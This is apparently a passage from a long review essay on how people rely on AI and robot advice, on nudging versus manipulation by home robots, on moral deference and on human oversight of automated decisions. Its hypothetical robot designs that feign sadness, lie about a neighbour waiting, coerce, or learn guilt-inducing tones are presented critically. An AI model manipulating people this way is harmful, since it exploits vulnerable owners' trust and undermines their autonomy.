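Studies conflict on whether displaying a machine's confidence helps people decide when to follow it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying confidence led people to agree with the machine more when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with a computer's help, and stated confidence poorly predicted whether they switched to its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying confidence had no significant effect on average.

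*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that when a machine expressed doubt in words, people accepted its answers less but were no more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the machine's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

A machine can also show uncertainty by giving its two most likely answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller rise may be due to chance. The second answer therefore led people to follow the model more often when it was right, but did little to help them catch its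 errors.

### Explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an explanation separately from that of the answer it supports. Twenty-seven people worked on visual puzzles in which a panel was missing from a pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the machine's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same (48.8%), but their confidence rose.

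In a second experiment with such puzzles, people who read a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of the machine's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group. People who saw a probability for each possible answer agreed with fewer right answers (75.8%) but corrected more wrong ones (37.5%). With 20 people per group, these differences could be due to chance.

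Explanations did much better in a third experiment, which used written logic questions from an American law school admission test. Researchers chose the questions so that the machine was right on 60% of them.

| What people saw with the machine's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
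| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations led people to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often, a rare combination in this research. People who read the explanations also did better than the machine alone, but the experiment can't establish complementarity because no group worked without the machine. Each group again had only 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so at least one is probably a mistake.

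The two kinds of task may differ in how easily people can check an explanation. A reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question's text, but checking a description of shapes may take as much work as solving the puzzle. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. *AI, Take the Wheel* similarly found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

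Explanations that people can't easily check tend to persuade them even when the advice is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), such explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both right and wrong, and made them less likely to ask a follow-up question. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but didn't improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

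### Answering first and waiting

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The simplest is asking for their own answer first. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reports that this can reduce overreliance on wrong advice, though people often find it annoying. A stricter version has them consider why the machine might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but that the most effective versions were also among the most frustrating.

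These steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that the machine's recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

Asking people for their own judgment first may also make them reject more correct advice. The clinicians in all seven datasets gave their own diagnosis first, and in five of the seven they accepted less than half of the correct advice that contradicted them. Nobody compared them with clinicians who saw the advice immediately, so the order may not be the cause. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* couldn't measure this effect because it gave only wrong advice to its 150 participants, who judged defendants' guilt.

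A forced pause lets people see the advice but makes them wait before they can accept it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) inserted such pauses when people's trust in the machine was high, and found that this reduced overreliance. Targeting the pause makes sense because people who already doubt the machine have less need to be slowed down.

Extra time alone is not enough. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong advice more. A person who lacks the knowledge to spot an error may use the time to convince herself that the advice is right. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research on brief pauses in conversation, in which people skimmed when the delay was too short and found it a burden when it was too long. More elaborate procedures can also cause underreliance. In *Fine-Grained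 Appropriate Reliance* (2025), a step-by-step decision procedure could reduce overreliance, but people who made a mistake at one step sometimes went on to reject good advice.

### Advisers that sometimes abstain

A machine can also withhold advice when its answer is doubtful. In the example with two levels of confidence, it could give none on the half of the questions where it is right only 62% of the time. The person would answer those questions herself and reach the same 84, without having to interpret any figures.

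Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how an AI's withholding advice on some decisions affects whether people accept the advice it does give. They had 455 adults make eight financial decisions on a screen, such as choosing a credit card. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

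| How people rated their financial skills | Always advised | Sometimes no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of ratings (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstaining made people who rated themselves as experts more receptive. The others became less receptive, though that may be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions probably isn't due to chance (p = 0.016). Reactions depended on how skilled people believed they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted.

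Occasionally withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% during the session when the AI always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing up advice. The experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but by the study's estimate the reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

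The experiment can't show whether abstaining makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, because all the advice was right. The program also withheld advice at random. A machine that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would also withhold some bad advice, so the advice it did give should be better. But it could leave people who depend on it without help on the hardest questions.

### Several advisers at once

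In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people in Japan written advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right in 70% of cases. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. Before seeing the advice, they gave their own answers, which were right 64% of the time on average.

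Using three advisers instead of one raised accuracy from about 71% to 74% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task, with no detectable change on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not detectably better than one in any task. If advisers with 70% accuracy made independent errors, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. These advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped, which would make the majority right less often.

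Participants relied heavily on agreement between the advisers. The table covers the groups with three advisers and the cases where the majority contradicted the participant's first answer.

| Task | Right advice accepted: unanimous | Right advice accepted: split | Right answers kept: unanimous | Right answers kept: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
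| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Participants followed unanimous advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Some of that was reasonable, because unanimous advisers were right more often than divided ones. But some participants described pressure to go along with the majority, and a company could easily create a false majority by running several copies of one program.

Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority opinions, because one dissenter among five advisers made people less likely to adopt the majority's answer in two tasks. When people predicted reoffending, however, one dissenter cut their acceptance of right advice from 68% to 35% and made them no more likely to keep their own right answers. People's accuracy did not improve when the advisers split three to two. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone had no detectable effect on accuracy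 or reliance.

### Advice from a robot that speaks

Long explanations and lists of opinions are poorly suited to speech because a listener has to remember what the robot said and can't go back over it as a reader can. The middle column below lists suggested shorter versions of the remedies. These are all inferences, and the last column lists what researchers have tested.

| Remedy | Possible version for a robot (inference) | What researchers have tested |
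|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Say "I'm not sure, but..." only before doubtful advice | Confidence figures and hedged wording in text, with mixed results |
| Explanation | Give one fact the person can check, such as the wording on a tablet box | Written explanations, which help most when checking is easy |
| Own answer first | Ask what the person was planning to do | Answers given on a screen before the advice appears |
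| Forced pause | Ask for confirmation before a lasting change, but not before a routine reminder | Forced pauses on a screen |
| Abstention | Say that it can't judge this and name someone who can | Random silences on a screen, without a referral |
| Several advisers | Mention in one sentence that another system disagrees | Written advice from three or five programs |

The evidence on whether machines should express uncertainty is mixed. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance. In other research, hedging made people less likely to accept advice but did not improve accuracy. If a robot hedged all its advice, its owner could not tell which advice was doubtful.

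Researchers have tested some signals of doubt on physical robots. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) describes a robot arm that hesitated as people do when they and someone else reach for the same object. It also cites a study in which nonverbal warnings before a robot performed poorly gave people more suitable expectations. These studies concern how people work alongside a robot, and don't show whether a robot's hesitation would lead its owner to reject wrong advice about her medication.

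Silence is also harder to interpret in speech. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) lists delayed responses and speech recognition errors among the normal limitations of robots in real use. A listener can't tell whether a three-second pause means the advice is doubtful, she should think it over, or the connection is slow. A robot should therefore probably say when its advice is doubtful.

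The woman with the talking doll may be more like the people who rated their skills low than like the self-rated experts. If the doll said only that it had no advice about her dizziness, she might stop asking it or assume that nothing was wrong. The doll would address both risks by telling her to ring the doctor, though nobody in the abstention experiment received such a referral.

Which remedies make sense depends on how much time people have. *Who Thinks First?* cites research in which early access to a language model supported people's critical thinking when they were short of time, but could impair it when they had enough. That research used software rather than robots, but it suggests that a robot guide in a burning building should not first ask people which exit they would choose. Its designers have to check its guidance beforehand and have it direct people to the marked exits whenever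 it has no reliable route.

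## Nudging, persuasion and moral advice: limits on influence

A robot that guides people out of a burning building helps them do what they already want to do, but at home a person may have good reasons to refuse correct advice. Suppose a manufacturer designs a companion robot to get its owner out for a walk every day. The owner, Ruth, is 80 and lives alone, and on most days a walk would do her good. The robot could get her to go in several ways, some far less respectful than others.

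### Reasons, nudges, manipulation and coercion

The robot gives Ruth reasons if it tells her that she has been sitting for four hours, that the rain has stopped and that her physiotherapist recommended a daily walk. She can check each claim and decide how much it matters to her.

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. The robot might put Ruth's shoes by the door, or enter a walk in her diary for eleven every morning and leave it there unless she cancels it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the term popular in 2008, and their definition requires a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid. The definition is broad enough to include repeating a fact Ruth already knows, because a perfectly rational person wouldn't need to hear it twice. Calboli's *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?* excludes ordinary reminders and advice, following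 the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch.

Manipulation is harder to define. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider mistaken or inappropriate. If the robot hangs its head and tells Ruth that her staying in will make it sad all day, it invites sympathy for a feeling that its designers have no reason to think it has. Falsely telling her that her neighbour is waiting outside would also be manipulative. Ruth may benefit from the walk, and she can refuse it, but she goes because the robot has led her to misjudge the situation.

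Coercion makes refusal impossible or attaches serious consequences to it. The robot could keep the television off until Ruth has walked, or threaten to report her to her daughter. Ruth may understand what is happening and still have little choice.

Small design changes can move the same act into a different category. A diary entry becomes manipulative if the manufacturer hides the button that cancels it. If the robot repeats a reminder every ten minutes, it gives Ruth no new reason to go out, but going out may be the only way to escape the reminders.

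### Robots that promote fairness and charity

In *Robotic Nudges*, research ethicist Jason Borenstein and roboticist Ronald Arkin, both at Georgia Tech, consider robots that nudge their owners for the benefit of other people. Such a robot might direct Ruth's walk to a housebound neighbour's flat.

Their argument starts with nudges that benefit the person being nudged. People forget, get distracted and fail to do things they would gladly have done, such as joining a pension plan to which their employer adds money. A nudge can help them do what they would presumably choose with more information or a clearer head. Philosophers call this weak paternalism. Strong paternalism overrides a voluntary choice, as a law requiring motorcycle helmets does. If such nudges are sometimes acceptable, and the world would be better if more people acted justly, it is worth asking whether robots should nudge people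 towards justice.

Borenstein and Arkin take their account of justice from John Rawls's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asked what principles free and equal people would agree on if they did not know what their position in society would be. His first principle gives everyone the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. His second allows inequalities of wealth and authority only if they benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged.

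The robots would promote these principles through small everyday acts. A robot could smile when children share their toys and look disappointed when they refuse. Borenstein and Arkin cite research suggesting that children develop both a dislike of inequality and a favouritism towards their own group between the ages of three and eight. The robot might therefore also encourage them to play with children they know less well. For an adult, it could find free time in her diary and suggest helping with a literacy campaign, or tell her about a genuine emergency appeal.

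The step from Rawls to sharing toys is doubtful. Rawls meant his principles for the main institutions of society, such as its constitution and economic system, not for everyday personal choices. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that justice should govern personal choices too, but he was criticizing Rawls. Rawls did hold that individuals have a duty to help people in need when they can do so without excessive loss or risk to themselves, which is a better basis for the emergency appeal. Borenstein and Arkin present Rawls only as an illustration and leave open whether anyone should build such robots.

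One objection is that these nudges interfere with the owner's autonomy, her ability to make meaningful choices about her own life. Weak paternalism can't justify nudging Ruth to visit the neighbour, because the visit is for the neighbour's sake. Ruth may also have already considered going and decided against it. Borenstein and Arkin reply in part that an owner can switch a robot off, so its influence is easier to reverse than that of a drug meant to improve people's morals.

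Much therefore depends on how much control Ruth has. Borenstein and Arkin compare three designs:

| Design | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Opt in | The robot suggests visits only if she has turned this feature on |
| Opt out | It suggests visits from the start, until she turns the feature off |
| No way out | She can't turn the feature off, except by not using the robot |

If Ruth opts in, the robot is helping her pursue her own aim, so the objection from autonomy is much weaker. But the feature would then mainly reach people who already want to do more for others. An opt-out design would reach many more, largely because people tend to keep default settings, so leaving the feature on is weak evidence that they agree with the robot's aims. Borenstein and Arkin compare the third design to speed limiters in cars. The comparison is weak because speeding puts other people's lives at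 risk, and Ruth's staying at home does not.

People also disagree about what is right, even within one culture. In *A Metaethical Reflection*, Borenstein, Arkin and Alan Wagner, one of the researchers behind the staged fire, point out that some parents are strict and others lenient, so there may be no single right way for a robot to teach a child to share. Moral theories also conflict, for instance over whether the robot may lie to Ruth to get her to visit. Agreeing that charity is good wouldn't settle how much to give. In *Nudging for Good*, Borenstein and Arkin imagine owners who donate so much that they can't pay their bills. The robot's designers would have to give it some rule for balancing Ruth's needs against those of her family and of strangers.

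The designers may also have interests they do not disclose. *Nudging for Good* suggests that a robot could recommend a heart charity to an owner whose family has a history of heart disease, and that a request is more likely to succeed if the robot detects a "vulnerable moment". Borenstein and Arkin recognise that a company could use the same personal profile to sell things, and that hackers might use the robot for worse purposes. They mention Hello Barbie, a doll that sent children's speech to software in the cloud. Parents feared this would allow hidden advertising. If a café paid the manufacturer to send walkers past its door, Ruth would hear only a friendly suggestion about the route. A rule against paid nudges would protect her better than a line in the terms of use.

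### Can a designer avoid influencing people?

Defenders of nudging often reply that every design influences choice. Ruth's robot has to stand somewhere, speak in some tone and mention some things before others. If it leaves her diary blank, staying in becomes the default. Influence can also be accidental. *Robotic Nudges* cites a study in which owning a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, apparently made people want to be cleaner. *Nudging for Good* quotes B. J. Fogg, an expert on persuasive technology, who observed that most of computers' effects on people's behaviour were unplanned side effects.

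This reply shows that designers are responsible for a robot's influence even if they refuse to think about it. A robot that keeps Ruth entertained in her armchair all day may harm her more than a diary entry would, even if nobody intended it. But although some influence is unavoidable, that does not justify any particular form of it. For example, a designer has to give the robot some tone of voice, but does not have to make it sound hurt.

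The alternatives also differ morally. *Nudging for Good* lists ten questions for judging a nudge, including whether the person is aware of it, whether it engages her reasoning, whether she can avoid it, who benefits and whether refusing has bad consequences. The diary entry does well on most of these, because Ruth can see it, can remove it without bad consequences and benefits from it herself. The robot's hanging its head does badly, even though it encourages her to take the same walk.

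The reply is weakest for robots that learn. Suppose the software tries three tones of voice over several months. Ruth goes out after 40% of the neutral suggestions, 45% of the cheerful ones and 60% of the hurt ones. A program that maximises the number of walks will settle on the hurt tone, although no designer chose it. A badly placed chair also affects whether Ruth goes out, but it doesn't adapt to whatever she finds hardest to refuse. Designers of a learning robot therefore have to rule out some methods in advance. They could also have the robot sometimes ask Ruth whether she is glad she went, and count only the walks she approves of, although a robot that can influence her walks may be able to influence her answers too.

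### Transparency when the nudge is a look or a tone

Calboli describes transparency as a way to protect people's autonomy. People should be able to detect an attempt to influence them, recognise its aim and resist it if they wish. This differs from being able to find out how a program reached its recommendation.

Some nudges easily meet this standard. A cooling-off period after a purchase is visible and encourages careful thought. The picture of a fly in an airport urinal works on automatic behaviour, but its purpose is obvious. Defaults are a harder case, because people may notice that someone has booked a vaccination for them without realising how much the booking affects their decision.

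The robot could label the entry in Ruth's diary as its own suggestion and explain how to delete it, but it can't easily label a glance. If it turns its head towards the door, it may be prompting her to go out, reacting to a noise or just moving as it talks. Such movements can put pressure on a robot's owner, but designers can't simply remove them because they also make the robot easy to understand. Explaining each one would be tiresome, and Calboli warns that too much disclosure could spoil the interaction. People who feel watched may also resist the robot to defend their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

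Ruth may be affected even if she knows what the robot is doing. Borenstein and Arkin mention Pleo, a robot dinosaur that cries out as if in pain when someone pushes it over. The cries affect onlookers, though most presumably know it is a machine. A journalist or regulator can examine a written default because it is the same for everyone, but a robot that recognises faces can treat Ruth differently from her sister, and there is no record of its expressions unless it keeps one.

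Talking and reacting changed only a few more decisions in the online drone experiment, so it is unclear how much a robot's expressions add. Still, *Nudging for Good* suggests that a robot could show disappointment through "sad eyes" or its posture when its owner doesn't donate, and look happy when she does. It also cites a study by Jaap Ham and Cees Midden, who argued that social feedback from a robot changed people's energy use more than factual feedback did.

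A robot with a body can also nudge its owner indirectly, by changing their surroundings. Calboli gives the example of a robot that rearranges the pantry to change what people eat. If a robot moved Ruth's biscuits to the top shelf, she might never find out why.

Calboli asks whether users should be able to choose how much a robot discloses. Suppose an obese man believes he will lose weight only if he never knows when the robot is nudging him, and he asks for secrecy that he can never revoke. Calboli compares this to John Stuart Mill's example of a person who sells himself into slavery. The most troubling part of the request is that he couldn't revoke it. If he instead agreed to three months of unannounced nudges, could end them at any time and could later read a record of them, he would get much of the benefit without giving up control. Ruth could have a similar arrangement, with a plain-spoken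 setting and a monthly list of how often the robot prompted her and how it did so.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that publishes technical standards, has been working on this problem since June 2017 through its P7008 project. Its *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* covers systems that adapt as they subtly influence behaviour. Under the draft, organisations would follow set processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating such systems, and produce documents showing that they took adequate steps to prevent harm. In *Wanted*, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's call for participants, the organisers said the standard would respect people's "informed, non-coerced choice". The manufacturer of Ruth's robot might therefore have to write down what the hanging head is for, test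 whether people can refuse it, and keep checking after the robot is on sale.

P7008 is still a draft, so no manufacturer can yet claim to meet the finished standard. IEEE first authorised the project until the end of 2021. It was still active in August 2026, and IEEE (2026) lists no decision from June to September to approve or withdraw it. Other rules are further along. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), which concerns AI partners that imitate empathy, came out in June. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists an international draft on AI-enhanced nudging, ISO/IEC 25029, as open for public comment in Germany until 3 September.

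The documents P7008 requires would help an auditor find out why a robot behaves as it does, but a company could complete every step and still sell a robot that makes its owner feel guilty. An earlier IEEE description of the project defined nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations", which blurs the distinction designers most need to make, between suggestion and manipulation.

### Deferring on a moral question

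If the robot reports ice on the pavement, Ruth can stay in without checking, and nobody would find that strange. It would be stranger if she visited her neighbour and explained, "I can't see why I should, but the robot says I owe her a visit." Even people who take a machine's word on facts may feel that something is missing when she relies on it for a moral judgement.

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that morality requires people to understand why an act is right, not just to know that it is. Someone who understands this can explain it to others and work out what to do in the next case. Motive also matters, because visiting a neighbour out of concern seems to deserve more credit than visiting on instruction.

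Moral advice also has no agreed record of success. A weather service can compare its forecasts with the weather, but nobody can count how often a robot was right about what people owe their neighbours. People therefore have no figures to show that a robot is right about moral questions more often than they are, which would be a reason to defer to it.

The philosopher David Enoch gave the best reply in a 2014 defence of moral deference. Suppose a woman has to make a decision that may wrong other people, and she has good reason to think that a friend is less likely to make a mistake. If she insists on her own judgement in order to exercise her moral understanding, she puts others at greater risk for the sake of her own moral achievement, which looks self-indulgent, especially when the stakes are high.

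Enoch's argument convincingly answers the worries about understanding and credit, but it applies only if the woman can tell who judges better. She may remember several times when she disagreed with her friend and later adopted the friend's view. Ruth could keep a similar record of her robot's advice, but it would be weaker evidence, because a robot that talks to her every day may itself have changed her mind. Without better evidence, she should weigh the reasons in the robot's moral advice rather than simply adopt its verdict.

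This is less restrictive than it sounds, because many moral questions depend on facts. Whether Ruth should visit her neighbour depends partly on whether the neighbour is lonely and wants company, and Ruth can accept a reliable report about that. The robot can also remind her that the neighbour did her shopping last winter. If this persuades her to visit, she is acting on a reason she understands rather than deferring to the robot.

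Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner worry that some people will stop doing their own ethical analysis and defer to robots on important decisions. They cite the staged fire as evidence of excessive trust, but that experiment was about finding the way out of a building, not a moral question. They conclude that programming robots to follow formal laws or codes may be justifiable, but that too many problems remain unsolved to deploy a robot that tries to reason morally as a human does.

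### What people expect of a moral adviser

People may judge moral advice from a robot by different norms than advice from a human. In experiments, people usually blamed a human more for sacrificing one person to save several than for doing nothing, but they blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing. A robot adviser could therefore recommend either what people expect of robots or what they expect of the human it is advising.

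Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, recruited 555 people and tested this with an illustrated online story, without a physical robot. In the story, a runaway train in a mine will kill four miners unless a repairman diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. He asks an assistant for advice. The assistant was a human or a robot, depending on the group, and advised him either to divert the train or not to.

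| | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for advising him to divert the train (0 to 10) | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Blame for advising him not to | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Trust in ability after advice to divert (0 to 7) | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Trust in ability after advice not to | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Participants trusted and liked both human and robot advisers more when the adviser recommended saving the four people. They blamed robots more than humans overall, most clearly for advising the repairman not to act. They also trusted the robots' morals less (3.7 against 4.5), though they trusted the robots' ability no less overall.

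Starr and colleagues excluded the 39% of people in the robot groups who rejected the idea of blaming a robot, so the sample was selective. The scores measure how observers judge an adviser in a rare and extreme case, not which advice was right. A manufacturer that trained its robot to score highly would make it popular, but the robot would not necessarily give good advice.

People facing everyday dilemmas may not want an adviser that simply agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 adults in the US and the UK compare three chatbots on a screen. The participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight dilemmas with a reply from each chatbot. In one dilemma, someone must choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation.

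The researchers assumed that a participant who ranked caring for others above achievement would favour going to the party. One chatbot recommended going because being there shows care for the friend. Another recommended going because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third appealed to care but recommended staying at home, since friendships last longer when people don't overextend themselves.

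When participants said which chatbot they would ask about a similar decision, they chose as follows:

| The chatbot shared the participant's | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Values but not the favoured decision | 40% |
| Values and favoured decision | 31% |
| Favoured decision but not values | 29% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative justified in terms they already accept. That would suit a moral adviser well, because such advice gives people something to think about. But the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do. Someone who cares deeply about friends might still stay at home before an important presentation, and the third chatbot would be the one that agreed with that person. The 40% may therefore include many people who chose an adviser that supported their actual preference.

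Participants no longer clearly preferred any one chatbot when choosing for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. They declined to use any of them in 12% of choices when the chatbot would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. When it would draft a message for them to check, they declined in 27% of choices, although those situations were different. Many people evidently don't want a machine to act for them just because it shares their values.

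### Children, people with dementia and people in distress

Ruth can ignore her robot, change its settings or give it away, but these protections work only if she understands what it is doing and can refuse. Borenstein and Arkin report wide agreement that nudging is generally permissible for children and for people with diminished capacity. But they list children, people with some mental impairments, lonely people and older adults among the people technology can most easily manipulate. Weaker judgement can justify steering people away from harm, but it makes it harder to justify steering them for someone else's benefit. For example, a robot may remind a child to stop at the kerb, but it should not make her feel guilty about how she spends her pocket money.

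Suppose Ruth develops dementia. The robot suggests a walk and she declines, but ten minutes later she has forgotten the conversation. If the robot keeps asking, she has to keep refusing, and she may eventually give in because she is tired, even though each request is gentle. An opt-out setting doesn't help if she can't remember that it exists. The robot should store her refusal and respect it for the rest of the day. It should also not act sad, because she may believe that it is.

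Ruth's own refusals still matter, even if her daughter can agree to the robot's presence. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and capacity depends on the particular decision and the time. Ruth may be unable to manage her savings but able to decide not to go out. A robot in her home should accept her refusal to walk and should never ask her for donations.

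Deception is most tempting when a small amount of it would help. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner describe a project on whether it is acceptable for a robot to deceive an older adult while teaching her to sort pills, or a child during a board game. They asked laypeople and ethics experts about human-only versions of these situations and used the answers to guide how robots are programmed. Undeserved praise might keep a learner practising, but with pills it could also hide a dangerous mistake.

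Designers can sometimes direct a robot's influence at someone who is better able to resist it. Arkin has worked on a robot for people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face and hide what a person feels. The robot compares an estimate of the patient's embarrassment with how the caregiver seems to perceive it, and prompts the caregiver if the two are far apart. The caregiver can ignore the prompt much more easily than a patient could resist pressure from a robot.

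Parents usually give consent for their children, but children may be easier to sway than adults, as in the study where children conformed to a group of robots and adults did not. Calboli mentions an experiment in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, nudged children aged five to ten. If a robot smiles whenever a child shares a toy, she may learn to share, or only to look for the smile. To find out, researchers would have to watch whether she still shares after the robot has gone. If the robot gives her a reason, such as "he has been waiting a long time", she can use that reason without the robot. IEEE has started a project, P7027, on safety and trust in relationships between people and robots in homes, schools and other places with children.

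People in distress usually regain their ability to judge and refuse, so the main task is to protect them until they do. In the week after a funeral, Ruth might agree to almost anything that keeps the robot friendly. The British trial of personal advice showed that designers cannot count on people in difficulty to be more guarded. So if a "vulnerable moment" makes a donation more likely, that is a good reason not to ask for one then.

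During such a period, the robot should not ask Ruth to do things for other people's benefit or show disappointment. It can still offer to call someone and give her plain reasons to go out. She could also decide while she is well what it may do when she is not, such as telling her daughter if she has not left the flat for three days. She should be able to withdraw that permission at any time, even on the third day.

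## When the machine decides: authority, refusal and responsibility

If Ruth lets her robot message her daughter whenever Ruth has not left the flat for three days, she has delegated a small decision. On the third evening the robot sends the message unless Ruth stops it, even if she has forgotten about it or fallen asleep. A mistake can take effect without anyone approving it. Who can stop the machine, how long they have and who answers for the result therefore matter much more than when a robot only gives advice.

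### Stopping a machine in time

The right to stop a machine is of little use unless the person knows the machine is about to act and has time to understand the situation. Suppose Ruth's robot reorders her tablets automatically and gives her an hour to cancel. If she naps through that hour, she cannot stop the order. If her doctor changed the prescription last week, sending the notice to her daughter as well helps only if her daughter knows about the change.

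Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching a computer lacks that feel and must act on very little information when something suddenly fails.

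Bainbridge's advice therefore depends on how quickly someone or something must respond. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a person can take over. If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. Where engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the plant.

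The same reasoning applies in a home. A message to Ruth's daughter can be held for an hour to allow a veto. A robot that lifts Ruth out of bed has to ask before it starts, because a veto halfway through the lift wouldn't be useful. Pressing its stop button should make it lower her gently, since freezing with her in the air would be dangerous.

Bainbridge also doubted that people can supervise a machine just by watching it. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no obvious way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The task is easier when the person has information the machine lacks. A nurse who can't repeat a program's calculation in her head can still notice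 that it has the wrong weight for a patient.

### When approval becomes routine

Suppose software recommends changes to the care of people living at home, and a nurse has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48 and has to approve the other 152 unread. If ten of the 200 are wrong, and she picks the 48 at random and spots every mistake among them, she will stop two or three of the ten on average. The records will list her as the decision maker for all 200, although the software in effect decided 152 of them.

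The nurse approves almost 99% of the recommendations, but this alone doesn't prove she has stopped deciding. The care service has to find out what she does when the software is wrong. It could plant some false recommendations, but Bainbridge warns that artificial failures make operators distrust the system. A safer test is to have the nurse decide a random sample of cases before she sees the recommendation, then compare those decisions with her answers after she sees it.

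A machine can also decide by leaving something out. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) describes research in which specialists reading mammograms with the help of a detection program missed cancers that the program had failed to mark. Nobody had told them to ignore the unmarked areas, but a missing mark worked as advice that nothing was there.

Chugunova and Sele report that stressing the supervisor's responsibility and accountability seems to reduce this kind of overreliance. That helps when people have time to check but don't. It would do little for the nurse, who would need fewer cases or better information about which ones to examine. She could catch more serious mistakes with the same 48 checks by using them on changes that are hard to reverse, such as stopping a medicine the patient can't safely go without.

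### Willing to rely, unwilling to hand over

Chugunova and Sele reviewed 118 experiments, most of them on software, from fields including psychology, economics, medicine and aviation. The version they published in a journal in 2022 covers 138. They set out to explain why some studies find algorithm aversion while others find that people follow machines too readily. They concluded that the result depends largely on who holds the authority. People accept a machine's support, sometimes too much of it, but are reluctant to give up the decision altogether.

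In one set of experiments, people's resistance to medical AI disappeared when the AI supported a doctor instead of replacing one. In another, people could leave a moral decision in medicine to a doctor, to a computer system or to a doctor advised by the system, and they most often chose the advised doctor. In a third experiment, people tended to choose a human over an algorithm to do a calculation that would earn money for someone else, and they punished others who chose the algorithm.

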